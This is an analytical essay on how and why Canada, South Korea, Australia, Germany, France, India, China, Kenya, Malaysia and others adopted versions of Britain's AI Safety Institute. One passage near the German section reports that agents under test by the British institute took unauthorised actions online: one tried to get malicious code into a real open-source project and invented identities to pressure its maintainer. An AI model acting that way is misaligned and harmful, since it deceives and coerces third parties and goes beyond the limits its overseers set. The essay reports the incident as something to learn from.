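Canadian officials have published something close to an internal justification, in a briefing written to help a minister answer questions in parliament. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024) suggests how the minister might explain what the institute would do about AI risks. It mentions disinformation, cyberattacks and bioweapons, but takes these dangers from the Bletchley Declaration. It adds that leaders repeated the concerns in Seoul and that Canada was acting "alongside its closest allies". The argument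 looks borrowed, since it includes no Canadian incident and no comparison with cheaper options. Officials wrote the note months after the decision, though, so it is better evidence of how they defended the institute than of why they wanted one.

According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the institute's C$50 million budget would last five years and was part of a C$2.4 billion package for developing and adopting AI. An office in the ministry would oversee the research agenda and deal with foreign partners. The National Research Council would run projects on the government's own priorities, such as cybersecurity. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, received C$27 million for research that scientists propose themselves. If that sum comes out of the C$50 million, as it appears to, more than half of the institute's money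 goes to researchers outside government.

Britain hired its own testers, while Canada funded existing researchers. Canada's choice makes sense for a country that, by its government's count, had 10% of the world's top AI researchers, the second-highest share of any country. Valérie Pisano, who heads the Montreal research institute Mila, said at the launch that many of Mila's researchers were already working on AI safety problems. Her remark supports the functional explanation, since the money went to people who could use it immediately, but it is unclear how much of their work would have happened without it.

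The career of Yoshua Bengio, one of those researchers, shows that Canada did more than copy Britain. Bengio founded Mila and was its scientific director when Canada launched its institute. He joined the British institute's advisory board in its first months and led work on the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the British institute organised. Canada's research programme then used that report as its first roadmap, according to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). DiMaggio and Powell called influence that spreads through a profession normative pressure. Canadians were already senior members of this profession, so some of the ideas Canada took from Britain had originated in Montreal.

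Canada could have funded nearly all of this research through a grant to CIFAR, without creating an institute. The institute added a recognised name and an office for international work. The research function therefore explains most of the spending, while the decision to create an institute probably owes more to the summits and to Canada's allies. This conclusion deserves moderate confidence. The April date weakens it because it followed the domestic budget timetable, not an international meeting.

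### South Korea

The public evidence on South Korea consists mainly of dates and a location. When the Bletchley summit ended in November 2023, Bloomberg reported that South Korea would host one of the next two summits. In May 2024 the South Korean government hosted that summit and announced an institute. The institute opened in November 2024, the same month the Network first met.

Leaders at the Seoul summit supported efforts to create AI safety institutes, and South Korea would have looked odd hosting it without one. On the timing test, this favours legitimacy as the explanation. But a summit can also act as a deadline for something officials already want, as North Carolina's three-month window did for local smoking rules. South Korean officials knew half a year in advance that they would be hosts, so they had time to talk to the British and form their own view of whether testing was worthwhile.

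Where a government places its institute is better evidence of what the institute does. South Korea put its institute under a public research organisation, where engineers can do technical work, whereas Japan chose a secretariat that would do no research and development. The South Korean institute has since worked with Singapore's to test whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks.

On balance, the dates suggest that the summit prompted South Korea's decision, but confidence in this conclusion is low. A South Korean budget request from before Bletchley for a body to test AI models would be enough to reverse it.

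### The EU AI Office as a contrast

The EU's AI Office is much easier to explain. Araujo and colleagues note that the EU was designing an institution to govern AI by 2021, two years before the British institute existed. It launched the office in 2024 to enforce the AI Act, which is a very clear functional reason to create a public body. None of the five national institutes had a law to enforce, though the American institute came closest, with its duties under an executive order.

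The EU copied only the role of a safety institute. The Commission added this role for the sake of the Network, and it seems to have been slow to take effect. More than 100 days after the launch, the office had hired neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The British institute had brought in leading researchers within 81 days. The think tank concluded that the office might be the wrong place for a safety institute. Another possible reason for the slow hiring is that a new regulator fills its regulatory posts first.

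The Network accepted the office despite its legal powers and much broader remit, so foreign partners evidently didn't insist on the British form. If Japan or Canada copied parts of that form, they didn't do so to meet a condition of entry.

### What did the five copy, and did need decide the order?

The table compares the five institutes with the British original. For the United States, "shared" is a safer description than "copied", because the American and British governments may have developed their plans together.

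| Country | Copied or shared | Left out or changed | Likeliest explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Name; tests of advanced models; no regulatory powers | Narrow focus on the gravest risks; start-up structure | Parallel answer to the same problem, perhaps hurried by rivalry | Moderate |
| Japan | Name; interest in evaluation methods | In-house research | Emulation of a norm, or a bid for influence | Moderate |
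| Canada | Name; concern with the most advanced systems | Large in-house team of testers | Research need, in a form that the summits encouraged | Moderate |
| Singapore | Name; technical testing | New organisation; narrow focus on the gravest risks | Existing skill under a useful title | Fairly high |
| South Korea | Name; technical role | Start-up structure | Prompted by hosting the summit | Low |

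All five adopted the name, which was easy to copy, but none reproduced the start-up inside government that let Britain hire quickly. Britain's institute also sits within a ministry, but its founders gave it unusual freedom, whereas Japan's has had to recruit within civil service restrictions. Access to models before release spread least. When the Centre for Future Generations compared six bodies in September 2024, it listed pre-release tests only for the British and American institutes.

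The governments adopted the features that were easy to copy and left out the harder ones, as one would expect if they were copying for recognition. This isn't conclusive, because a government can badly want access and still not get it. Canada and Singapore also had sensible reasons to use researchers they already had.

Need poorly explains the order in which countries set up institutes. If need means having models to test, investment in AI is a rough measure of it. Britain's AI industry received $4.4 billion of investment in 2022, less than a third of China's total and less than a tenth of America's, according to Stanford University figures cited by Bloomberg. By that measure, the United States should have come first and China second, with Britain some way behind. Instead, Britain came first, the United States was the first to follow, and China still has no institute that observers agree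 is working.

The United States was the first of the five, which does not fit another possible meaning of need, the lack of any independent evidence about foreign models. It had most of the leading developers on its own soil and already had their voluntary commitments, so by that measure it should have been last. There is also little order to explain, because only about six months separate the first announcement from the last, and the ranking depends on which event is counted. Canada is third by its promise of funding but last or nearly last by its launch, and Singapore's centre was already working before Britain had a taskforce.

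The diplomatic calendar explains the timing better. The United States announced its institute on the first day of the Bletchley summit, and Prime Minister Kishida announced Japan's the same month the Hiroshima process produced its framework. Singapore acted the day after the Seoul summit, and South Korea acted while hosting it. Canada's funding pledge doesn't fit this pattern, although its institute launched just before the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met.

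Governments benefit from having something to announce at a summit, which could explain these dates whatever the motives were. But they could also have announced a research grant or a new testing programme, and either would have been consistent with the Seoul texts. All five governments called what they had an AI safety institute, which suggests that by May 2024 the name itself had value among the governments that attended these meetings.

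## What do the decisions of Australia and Germany reveal?

Australia and Germany both signed the Seoul Statement of Intent in May 2024, but Australia's government didn't announce an institute until eighteen months later, and Germany's took two years to decide to found one. The delay makes them good test cases. The first five governments to follow Britain had almost no British results to read, so it means little that they didn't study any. By late 2025, many British results were available. The theories also expect late adopters in particular to follow a norm, whatever their own needs.

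Both decisions are unusually well documented. In July 2026 the Australian industry department released internal papers under freedom of information law. In Germany, think tanks, lawyers and an industry association argued in writing over which parts of the British institute to copy.

### What the Australian papers contain

The earlier of the two main papers is the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), a briefing for Tim Ayres, the industry minister. Officials cleared it on 24 November 2025, the day before he announced the institute. The only reason it gives for the announcement is to "reaffirm Australia's commitment" to work with other countries on AI safety under the texts of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. The readable parts mention no Australian incident and no test result from abroad. Much of the rest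 concerns presentation. Officials had already drafted a media release and talking points at the request of the minister's office, and noted that the announcement date fell in AI Week and coincided with an industry event at the National Press Club.

The briefing is weaker evidence that Australia copied for legitimacy than it first appears. The government had already decided to have an institute, and officials asked Ayres only to note how the department would carry out that decision, so they didn't need to argue for an institute. The department also withheld the first of the briefing's key points, and part of the passage on the announcement, under the exemption for cabinet deliberations. It withheld other passages as internal advice or on grounds of national security. If officials had warned of a particular threat, or compared an institute with cheaper options, they would probably have done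 so in the withheld passages. The released papers are therefore better evidence of how officials expected the government to explain the institute than of why the cabinet wanted it.

The ministers made the summit argument more strongly in public than their officials had. At the press conference, which the government published as *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (Ayres, 2025), the assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, told reporters that Australia had committed in Seoul to establishing an institute and was now delivering. The Seoul texts express support for institutes or similar bodies but contain no promise to establish one. The briefing's phrase, a commitment "to collaborate", was closer to the Seoul wording.

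In Germany too, people seem to have treated the loosely worded Seoul statement as more binding as they repeated it. Pralle and colleagues describe the German decision as implementing a commitment under the statement, and German advocates called that commitment a pledge that the government had yet to honour. Norms gain force in roughly this way, although the ministers also had a selfish reason to talk of a promise, because keeping a promise looks better than acting late.

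### A branch of a ministry

A second briefing, from February 2026, describes what the department was building. The institute would be a branch, one of the smaller units in an Australian ministry, within the Technology and Digital Policy Division. It would have no statutory powers and no role in enforcement. It would have four teams:

- **Emerging AI Risks** follows new developments in AI and the harms that people report.
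- **Technical AI Safety Evaluation** tests advanced models and does research on safety.
- **AI Risk Advisory** advises agencies and regulators, and deals with outside experts and the intelligence services.
- **AI Regulatory Engagement** handles requests from other public bodies and tracks whether regulators act on the risks that the institute identifies.

Only one of the four teams tests models. The last team follows up on warnings, whereas the founding paper for Britain's institute included only exchanging information. This is a sensible addition for a body that has no power to give orders.

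The plan was for the institute to hire staff through the public service's established procedures and buy computers under the usual procurement rules. Officials warned that both would take months and that the summer holidays would slow them down. They still set a target of 30 April 2026 for the institute to be able to test frontier models in-house.

According to the November briefing, the department had begun its risk monitoring and international work before the announcement. To that extent, the government gave existing work a new name, as Singapore had done.

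Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports that when David Pocock, an independent senator, asked why the institute's budget was so much smaller than its counterparts', Ayres replied that the government was making sure it was "set up much like the UK and Canadian safety institutes". The similarity he named was that all three belong to a government department. He was right, but that is the least important feature of the British institute, which has unusual freedom within its ministry and, as Pralle and colleagues note, pays better than the rest of the civil service. Australia copied the institute's place within a department but kept the ordinary rules.

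The Australian remit is also wider than the British one. Kate Conroy, the philosopher and air force reservist who heads the institute, has said it will deal with immediate harms to Australians, especially the most vulnerable, as well as frontier risks, according to *Red warning light*, from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making.

Two details count against the idea that the institute was for show. Its establishment plan included performance indicators and a framework for evaluating its work, whereas Meyer and Rowan would expect a decoupled organisation to keep its goals vague and avoid inspection. The government also appointed Conroy without announcing it, which Pocock complained about. A government that wanted an institute mainly for display would have been more likely to publicise the appointment.

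### Did the institute replace regulation in Australia?

Before Australia had an institute, its government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI while Ed Husic, Ayres's predecessor, was minister. Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI safety institute* reports that the government was warned to pause that work after its re-election in 2025, while Husic, no longer a minister, kept calling for an AI act. Dudley-Nicholson reported that the new institute replaced an advisory body, announced in 2024, that had been expected to develop the guardrails.

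The Australian government's statements support the view that the institute replaced rules. The November briefing calls the institute "a key element of Australia's regulatory approach", though the February briefing makes clear that it would not regulate. At the announcement, Charlton presented the institute as better than rules, arguing that any rules made that day would be out of date within six or twelve months, while an institute could keep learning.

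But the government might have dropped the guardrails even without the institute. The guardrails and the institute also do different jobs. The guardrails would have governed how organisations used AI in risky settings, and most of those organisations would never have dealt with a team that tests new models. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that the institute made it easier to go without binding rules, because ministers accused of neglect could point to it. Meyer and Rowan described recognised structures as offering this kind of protection. The protection was imperfect, since the opposition's industry spokesman, Alex Hawke, immediately said that the institute did not make up for the government's "dithering".

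The arrangement lasted about eight months. On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory", as reported in the law firm Gadens' summary, *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation* (2026). A new Office of AI in his department would draft them, and the government expected to introduce legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

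Charlton explained the thinking in a speech on 8 October, which the Russian technology site iXBT covered in *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026). He said that voluntary codes are often too weak when companies are under competitive pressure, and that detailed rules go out of date with each generation of models. He therefore wanted the government to set a standard for a company's safety process and leave the company to find, test and report its own risks, much as regulators do with workplace safety. He had also said in 2025 that fixed rules age quickly, but he was then arguing for an institute instead of rules.

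On 10 November 2026 the Australian government went further and said it would legislate mandatory protections for every frontier AI company operating in the country and propose a new regulator to enforce them, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents rapidly and publish their safety frameworks. The AI safety institute would give the regulator technical expertise. On the same day the government published the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website, and called the incident unacceptable.

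There is no draft bill or start date yet, and the government has not defined a frontier AI company or said who would do the independent evaluations. If the institute did them, it would have a legal basis for access that its British counterpart lacks. Australia would then have moved away from voluntary access, the feature the British model depends on most. The institute served as a substitute for binding rules between November 2025 and July 2026, but the government now intends to have both.

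### How Germany came to want an institute

German advocates made a detailed case for an institute more than a year before their government acted. In March 2025, in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, Fox and Leicht (2025) of the Kira Center, a German think tank on the risks of AI, urged the incoming government to follow Britain. Some of their arguments were about status. They wrote that other countries were in a race and Germany was not even in the stadium. Apart from Italy, it was the only Seoul signatory outside the Network. They also argued that spending as much as Britain did would show that Germany took the subject seriously.

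Fox and Leicht gave priority to their other arguments, which were about what a German institute would do, writing that Germany needed one for more than a seat at the table. Without its own experts, Germany would depend on American and British institutes to share their findings, and these might hold back anything that touched their own national interests. Foreign institutes also needed someone in Berlin who could understand a warning and act on it. The EU AI Office couldn't take on this role because it had no mandate for national security.

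Kira sent the article to the Chancellery and to the foreign, digital and economy ministries, according to *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister. The outgoing government did nothing with it, and its successor took more than a year to decide. This delay suggests that wanting to keep up with other countries was not enough to make German ministers act.

Then Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The German government had no access to the model at first, though its cybersecurity office, the BSI, was in contact with the company, according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). Germany now faced the dependence that Fox and Leicht had warned about. A public debate about whether attackers could use Mythos against the German financial system drew wider attention to the idea of an institute, according to Wählisch's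 *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026).

Germany's National Security Council made the decision on 8 June, at a meeting that also covered the situation in the Middle East. Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs the council, which his coalition created in 2025 to respond to crises. To Pralle and colleagues, the decision seems to be mainly about the challenges that advanced models pose for German cybersecurity. A government that wanted to please foreign partners could have announced the decision at a summit, as several earlier adopters did.

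The next day Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, said that the new body should quickly test models such as Mythos and advise the government. dpa also paraphrased him as saying that it was modelled on the British institute, but The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* attributes that claim to Bitkom, the German digital industry association. Pralle and colleagues write more cautiously that the initiative draws inspiration from institutions like Britain's. The accounts differ on how closely Germany meant to follow the British institute, but all cite Britain as the example.

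The institute, which the digital and interior ministries set up together (Invest in Berlin, 2026), formally opened in Berlin on 31 August. *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* reported that there was no photo call or ceremony. Ministers therefore passed up an easy chance for recognition, perhaps because they cared only about the work, or perhaps because they had little to show.

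### Bitkom's two arguments

Bitkom, which represents more than 2,300 companies, wanted an institute for two quite different reasons. One was status. The day after the council's decision, Bitkom (2026) told the press that Germany was drawing level with countries such as Britain, the United States and France. That argument would apply equally to an institute of any size.

Bitkom's position paper, *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, argues for a German institute on functional grounds. It cites the British evaluation of Mythos and recommends following the British example as closely as possible, particularly in the features that are hardest to copy. The institute should work like a technology start-up inside the government and begin by recruiting a technical head with an international reputation, who would attract a founding team. The paper argues that strong published research would persuade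 developers to share unreleased models, because they would benefit from the institute's competence. It also recommends that the state release funding in stages as the institute hires top people, which would make it hard for the institute to receive its full budget without expert staff.

Bitkom had studied what made the British institute work and asked for the same features as well as the name, which it would not have done if it had wanted only the appearance of an institute. But its members' interests also shaped the request. Bitkom wanted the institute to have no regulatory mandate and to stay out of data protection, consumer protection and labour law, where a critical report could cost its members money.

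In August 2026 the developer OpenAI also joined the campaign, registering as lobbying for a German institute and offering its experience from other countries, according to Lobbyregister's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026). The entry is dated two months after the decision, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI influenced that decision. But OpenAI may well influence the institute's design, as Dolowitz and Marsh would expect of those who carry policies between countries. It has worked with British testers, so it has reasons to prefer a German body of the same kind, and those reasons may differ from the public's.

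### What Germany has not decided

The institute's mandate is still open. The council's decision was mostly about cybersecurity, but the first phase covers security, under the BSI, and safety, under the Federal Network Agency. The digital ministry has announced a broader second phase in which the institute would examine the opportunities of AI as well as its risks. Bitkom wants a narrow mandate, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to include privacy, ethics, and the use of AI in areas such as employment and health care, according to Wählisch.

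The uncertainty matters in practice because a developer that shares an unreleased model wants to know what the institute might become. The two agencies at the institute's core make this worse because both have enforcement powers. In July 2026, the network agency took on the central coordinating role in Germany's implementation of the EU AI Act (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Developers could fear that the agency would use what they had told the institute in confidence to ask the European Commission to act against them. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute might share only general findings with the two agencies, but that would be awkward while they make up most of the institute.

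**The legal form** matters because of pay. Wildberger wants world-class experts, and ordinary German public-sector salaries may not attract them. The *Besserstellungsverbot* bars bodies that depend on federal money from paying staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Kira, Bitkom and Pralle and colleagues all favour a federally owned GmbH, or limited liability company. Their precedent is SPRIND, a federal company that funds high-risk innovation. A 2023 law lets SPRIND make exceptions to the pay rule when it has compelling reasons, and carry up to 30% of its yearly federal allocation across financial years. Pralle and colleagues point out that these freedoms come from the law rather than the company form, so a GmbH without a similar law would gain much less. In July the government told parliament that it could not yet give details.

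Ayres thought Australia's institute resembled Britain's because each was part of a government department. The Germans who most want to reproduce the British institute would put theirs in a company, because they doubt that an ordinary German authority could hire and pay as the British one does. Australia's institute is closer to Britain's in legal form, but the German proposal, if the government adopted it, would be closer in the features that let the British institute do its work.

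Wählisch considers what happens after a finding the most important question. When the institute discovers a serious risk, someone has to decide which authority can demand a correction and when to tell the public. Australia is ahead on this, at least on paper, because one of its four teams tracks what regulators do about the risks they hear of.

The institute's permanent home is also undecided. Saarbrücken, Munich, Darmstadt and Dresden all had supporters during the summer, and the state of Saarland offered to cover the rent temporarily. After the government chose Berlin for the first phase, Saarland's economy minister said the state would try again for the second. An institute can evidently bring prestige to a region as well as to a country, and competition between regions could lead the government to choose the second site for reasons of regional policy rather than for where engineers would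 most like to work.

*Digitalgipfel der Bundesregierung*, a report for the broadcaster ZDF (Henrich, 2026), described Germany's institute as still being built up in November. Germany was also pressing for simpler EU rules on AI, and its pressure had helped to postpone some duties under the AI Act. The two countries are therefore moving in opposite directions. Australia began with an institute and is adding rules, while Germany already had the EU's rules, is adding an institute and wants lighter rules.

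### The five tests

The table applies the five tests for copying to both governments. The judgements are inferences from public documents, and the less obvious ones are explained after the table.

| Test | Australia | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Timing against need | No visible rise in need before the decision; leans towards legitimacy | Two months after Mythos; leans towards function |
| Stated reasons | Summit commitments in the briefing, safety as well in public; leans towards legitimacy, but with large redactions | Testing Mythos and protecting networks; leans towards function |
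| Study of results | None in the readable papers; weak evidence either way | Advocates cited British results, the government's own study is unknown; leans slightly towards function |
| Costly features | A testing team and agreements with developers, but ordinary hiring; leans slightly towards function | Borrowed capacity, with pay and legal form undecided; no clear lean |
| Later resources | Joint tests and a larger role planned; leans slightly towards function | Too early to tell |

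Domestic politics explains the timing of the Australian announcement at least as well as foreign pressure does. The announcement came a week before the National AI Plan, which needed a safety component, and nine days before the Network met in San Diego, where the department wanted to make the institute known. Nothing suggests that AI had become more dangerous to Australians that month. Mythos can't have been a reason, because Anthropic announced it more than four months later.

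Australian officials had at least one good opportunity to study the British institute's results. When its chief technology officer visited in 2025, they could have asked her what the tests had found and what had gone wrong. Their department has not released any record of such a discussion. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced Britain's agreement with Australia only in May 2026, so the agreement can influence how the Australian institute works but not why it exists. The same is true for Germany of a Berlin conference that September, where officials from the two German agencies and a deputy director of the British institute discussed building the German one, according to the AI & Data Summit's *Panel* (2026).

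Others can also learn from a recent failure at the British institute. In July 2026, AI agents that it was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet, as Wählisch recounts. One tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the agents internet access and had not actively monitored them. It disclosed the incident itself and set out to change its practices. If German tests placed strict limits on agents from the beginning, that would be better evidence of learning than any number of references to the British model, because copying an institution's appearance does not bring over such precautions.

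In Australia, the evidence on costly features is mixed. The AI Safety Institute's website lists in-house specialists and memorandums of understanding on safety with frontier developers, so developers have agreed to some cooperation. The tests it describes are joint exercises with the Network, which don't show whether the department met its target of testing frontier models itself by the end of April. The site also repeats, almost word for word, that Australia should remain "informed, credible and connected" as approaches to AI safety develop elsewhere. Being informed helps the institute do its work, but the wish to be credible and connected is largely about how other countries see Australia.

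Australia probably founded its institute because a respected group of countries had them and because the government needed a safety measure for its national plan. Confidence in this is only low to moderate, since one unredacted page could overturn it. Germany's decision looks more like a response to a real problem (moderate confidence). Germany has the stronger evidence of need but has so far shown less willingness than Australia to pay for the difficult parts.

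### Could Mythos explain the German decision by itself?

Gilardi's "spurious diffusion", in which governments react separately to the same pressure, is a serious possibility in Germany's case. German officials could not examine Mythos, and people were worried about the banks. A government that had never heard of the British institute might well have wanted its own testers within a few months.

However, the dates make it hard to argue that no copying took place. In March 2025, Kira had already proposed a non-regulatory institute on the British pattern, set up as a GmbH and offering recruits competitive terms. Bitkom's paper asked for the same legal form and competitive terms after Mythos. The shock can't have produced a design that was already more than a year old, but it gave ministers a reason to take up a proposal they had so far ignored.

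Governments could also have responded to Mythos in other ways. In May 2026 the Australian home affairs department told agencies that they didn't need access to the most advanced models to defend themselves and should fix their basic security first, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* (2026). Germany could have given the BSI more engineers and a clear instruction to test new models. The first phase of its institute is close to that, since the institute consists mainly of the BSI and the network agency. The foreign example added a separate name, a place among similar bodies abroad and a plan for a more independent body later.

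Italy signed the same statement in Seoul and learned about Mythos at the same time, but it has not founded an institute. The shock was therefore not enough to produce one in every country whose government had endorsed the idea. Unlike Italy, Germany had organised advocates with a finished proposal, and perhaps a more alarmed public.

Germany does not fit well with the prediction that late adopters copy for legitimacy. In Tolbert and Zucker's study, need stopped predicting which cities adopted civil service rules once people took the rules for granted. Germany ignored the norm for two years while the number of institutes grew, and acted when its need rose. Australia fits the prediction better because it adopted without any visible change in need.

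A single case can't refute a tendency, though, and Germany may not count as a late adopter. It was second to last among the ten governments that signed in Seoul, but only about the ninth in the world to have a working national institute. Most governments still don't have one and attract no criticism for it, so institutes are far from being as widely expected as civil service rules were in American cities by 1915. The prediction may apply only to much later adopters, such as the thirtieth.

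The National Security Council's papers would be the best evidence of how Mythos and the British example combined to shape Germany's decision. If ministers began with Mythos and discussed several responses, such as more staff for the BSI, the shock of the model was the main cause. If the first draft already proposed a German AISI, the British example had determined the response before the council met.

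## Which governments changed the model, and did the copies follow when the originals were renamed?

The Australian and German institutes are recognisable versions of the British one, but several other governments changed the model much more. France and India gave the work to existing organisations, Chinese experts formed an association that does not test models itself, and Kenya joined the Network without founding an institute.

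Some policy transfer researchers call such changes "translation", meaning that the people who import an institution remake it to fit their own aims. Dolowitz and Marsh's four degrees of transfer, from copying to inspiration, measure how much of the original survives. Translation researchers look more closely at what the importers added and what they gained. For example, the head of a laboratory might use the foreign title to win funding for tests the laboratory was already running.

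Translation is compatible with either motive. Officials who replace tests for bioweapons risks with tests of chatbots in local languages may have thought hard about what their country needs. Officials who leave out testing probably wanted something else. A country can adopt a safety institute's name, its work testing advanced models and studying their risks, or only its place in meetings with other institutes.

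### France

Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, announced the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, according to InDiplomacy. The government therefore had an institute to present when France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February.

The institute brings together four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the digital regulation centre PEReN and the testing laboratory LNE (LNE, 2025). Wählisch notes that the government did not create a separate legal entity. A defence and security office under the prime minister and the government's directorate for enterprise lead the institute jointly. This pairing matches its two official aims, to protect national security and to build the public trust that widespread use of AI requires.

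LNE had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotic systems, so France was testing AI long before Britain set up its institute. Most of those tests can't have involved frontier models, which are much newer, but a laboratory with that record didn't need a foreign example to see the point of testing.

French officials presented their institute as something new rather than a copy. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), by the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, describes INESIA as "une première en Europe" (a first in Europe), although the British institute had by then existed for more than a year. The claim suggests that the government sought prestige by leading rather than by resembling Britain.

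France adopted the function of an AI safety institute but chose its own name, INESIA. It already had a seat in the Network, which it joined two months before INESIA opened. AISI reported in 2026 that INESIA has since advised testers with little money to start by asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, and then to run light tests to see whether anything deserves a closer look. That advice would be useful to the smaller institutes, most of which could never match Britain's budget.

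### India

India's government announced its institute in the same month as France's and, like France's, divided the work among existing organisations. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the two countries as examples of a wider change. By February 2025 ten jurisdictions had launched such bodies, but the early focus on catastrophic risks had weakened. When they announced their institutes, neither the French nor the Indian government discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control.

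Indian advocates are concerned with local users and languages. This implies a wider idea of safety than Britain's, because it covers ordinary products that would never help anyone build a weapon. The concern is also reasonable, since foreign testers have less reason than Indian ones to look for safeguards that fail in Hindi.

A network of universities could do such work cheaply, because the linguists and engineers are already there. But someone has to commission the tests and assemble the results, and the Indian government was still looking for a director sixteen months after the announcement. So far, India has adopted only the name and a plan for the function. It is also not a member of the Network, although the members arranged to meet at the AI summit it hosted in early 2026.

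### China

During 2024 several groups tried to become China's AI safety institute. In June, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced the Chinese AI Safety Network, which Araujo and colleagues found hard to assess. Zeng later led a separate institute for the city of Beijing, and other groups set up their own organisations or websites.

The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris summit, settling which Chinese organization would be the counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented it to foreign audiences as China's equivalent of those institutes.

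The association brings together universities, government-backed research centres and research groups under the industry ministry. Tsinghua University is at its centre and provides its address and telephone number. The member that most surprised Singer and colleagues was a ministry body concerned mainly with industrial development. They suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent development interests alongside the safety researchers. Because the association includes so many organisations, the government also does not have to choose one as the national authority.

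Fu wrote that the association had government support, but it is unclear which part of the government gave it. In June 2025 the association appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget. Its website existed only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the Chinese order. These details suggest that its founders designed it mainly to deal with foreigners. Singer and colleagues reached the same conclusion from dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

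China did not copy the British institute closely, even though DeepSeek and other Chinese developers make some of the world's most capable models. Chinese rules already required companies to evaluate generative AI, mainly to keep it from producing politically sensitive content, and several members of the association run their own tests. Some have checked whether models would help users make dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the tests is uncertain. An institute that only repeated this work would have added little at home.

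The founders also had more than one motive. Singer and colleagues think that the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions. The scientists involved had been worried about AI for years. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua and winner of the Turing Award, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing. The foreign institutes gave him and his colleagues a respectable way to raise a concern they already had. Unlike the security officials in the invented case of Arvenia, these experts promoted the foreign model themselves.

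The association's founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. In that respect the association is closer to the British institute's original concerns than France or India was. AI safety ideas have also spread in China outside the association. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic version of the safety commitments that developers had made in Seoul.

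China adopted the concern with extreme risks and presented its association as the counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, but it did not build a national testing body. Its government apparently wanted a seat in the Network most of all, and the Network has not given it one. The association's members have had to rely on contacts outside the Network, such as a joint exercise in which Singapore and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence tried to make AI systems misbehave.

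### Kenya and the African proposal

Kenya could join the Network without an institute because the Network's founding statement described its members as AI safety institutes "and government mandated offices" that support safety and evaluation (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Kenya's representative was Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy for technology.

The statement also called all the members technical organisations, though an envoy's office does not seem to fit that description. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), by researchers and practitioners from Africa, reports that no country on the continent had a dedicated AI safety institute or office, so Kenya had a seat among the members without having either.

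Kenya was still a sensible country to invite. An international index of responsible AI covered 41 African countries and recorded work on safety, accuracy and reliability in 11 of them. Kenya was the only one where it recorded government rules, government action and work by outside groups. Kenya's membership also strengthened the Network's claim to be international, since every other member is a rich country or the EU.

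Segun and colleagues want an African AI Safety Institute for the whole continent. The dangers they describe include faked recordings in elections, the loss of call-centre jobs to chatbots, and the electronic waste and water use that come with more computing. They extend "AI safety" to threats to the environment as well as to people. Their plan also includes an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, public education, policies to protect the human rights of the most vulnerable, and a yearly forum under the African Union.

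The proposed African institute would keep the foreign name but do a substantially different job, partly for practical reasons. Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, so its researchers struggle to run the large automated tests of frontier models that are a core part of the British institute's work. A continental body would let governments share scarce computers and specialists, although they would have to agree on who would pay and which languages to prioritize.

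The proposal also shows that people can want both influence and the work done. Segun and colleagues complain that African experts have little say in international debates on AI safety, but they also describe what those debates miss. Tests in Hausa or Amharic would give an African delegate something to contribute that no other delegate had. No government has yet founded the institute, so the researchers' design can't show what African ministers would pay for.

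### Malaysia

Malaysia announced its AI Safety Institute in July 2026, on the day Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim launched AI Malaysia Berhad, the new national AI company. The institute is to draw experts from government, industry and universities. Its duties include safety assessments and red-teaming, but also training, bringing in technology from abroad and helping organisations comply with regulations. Malaysia is preparing an AI law, so by the time the institute opens it may have rules to support, unlike the British institute, which has never had any.

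The government also wants Malaysia to become a regional hub for AI safety and governance, a goal motivated more by competition than by emulation. A hub has to offer its neighbours something they lack, and few countries in the region have spare red-teaming specialists. Malaysia is not in the Network, but Kuala Lumpur is to host the secretariat of the ASEAN network on AI safety.

Malaysia has adopted both the name and the function on paper. The announcement is too recent, and the division of work with AI Malaysia too vague, to tell whether Malaysia will carry out the function in practice.

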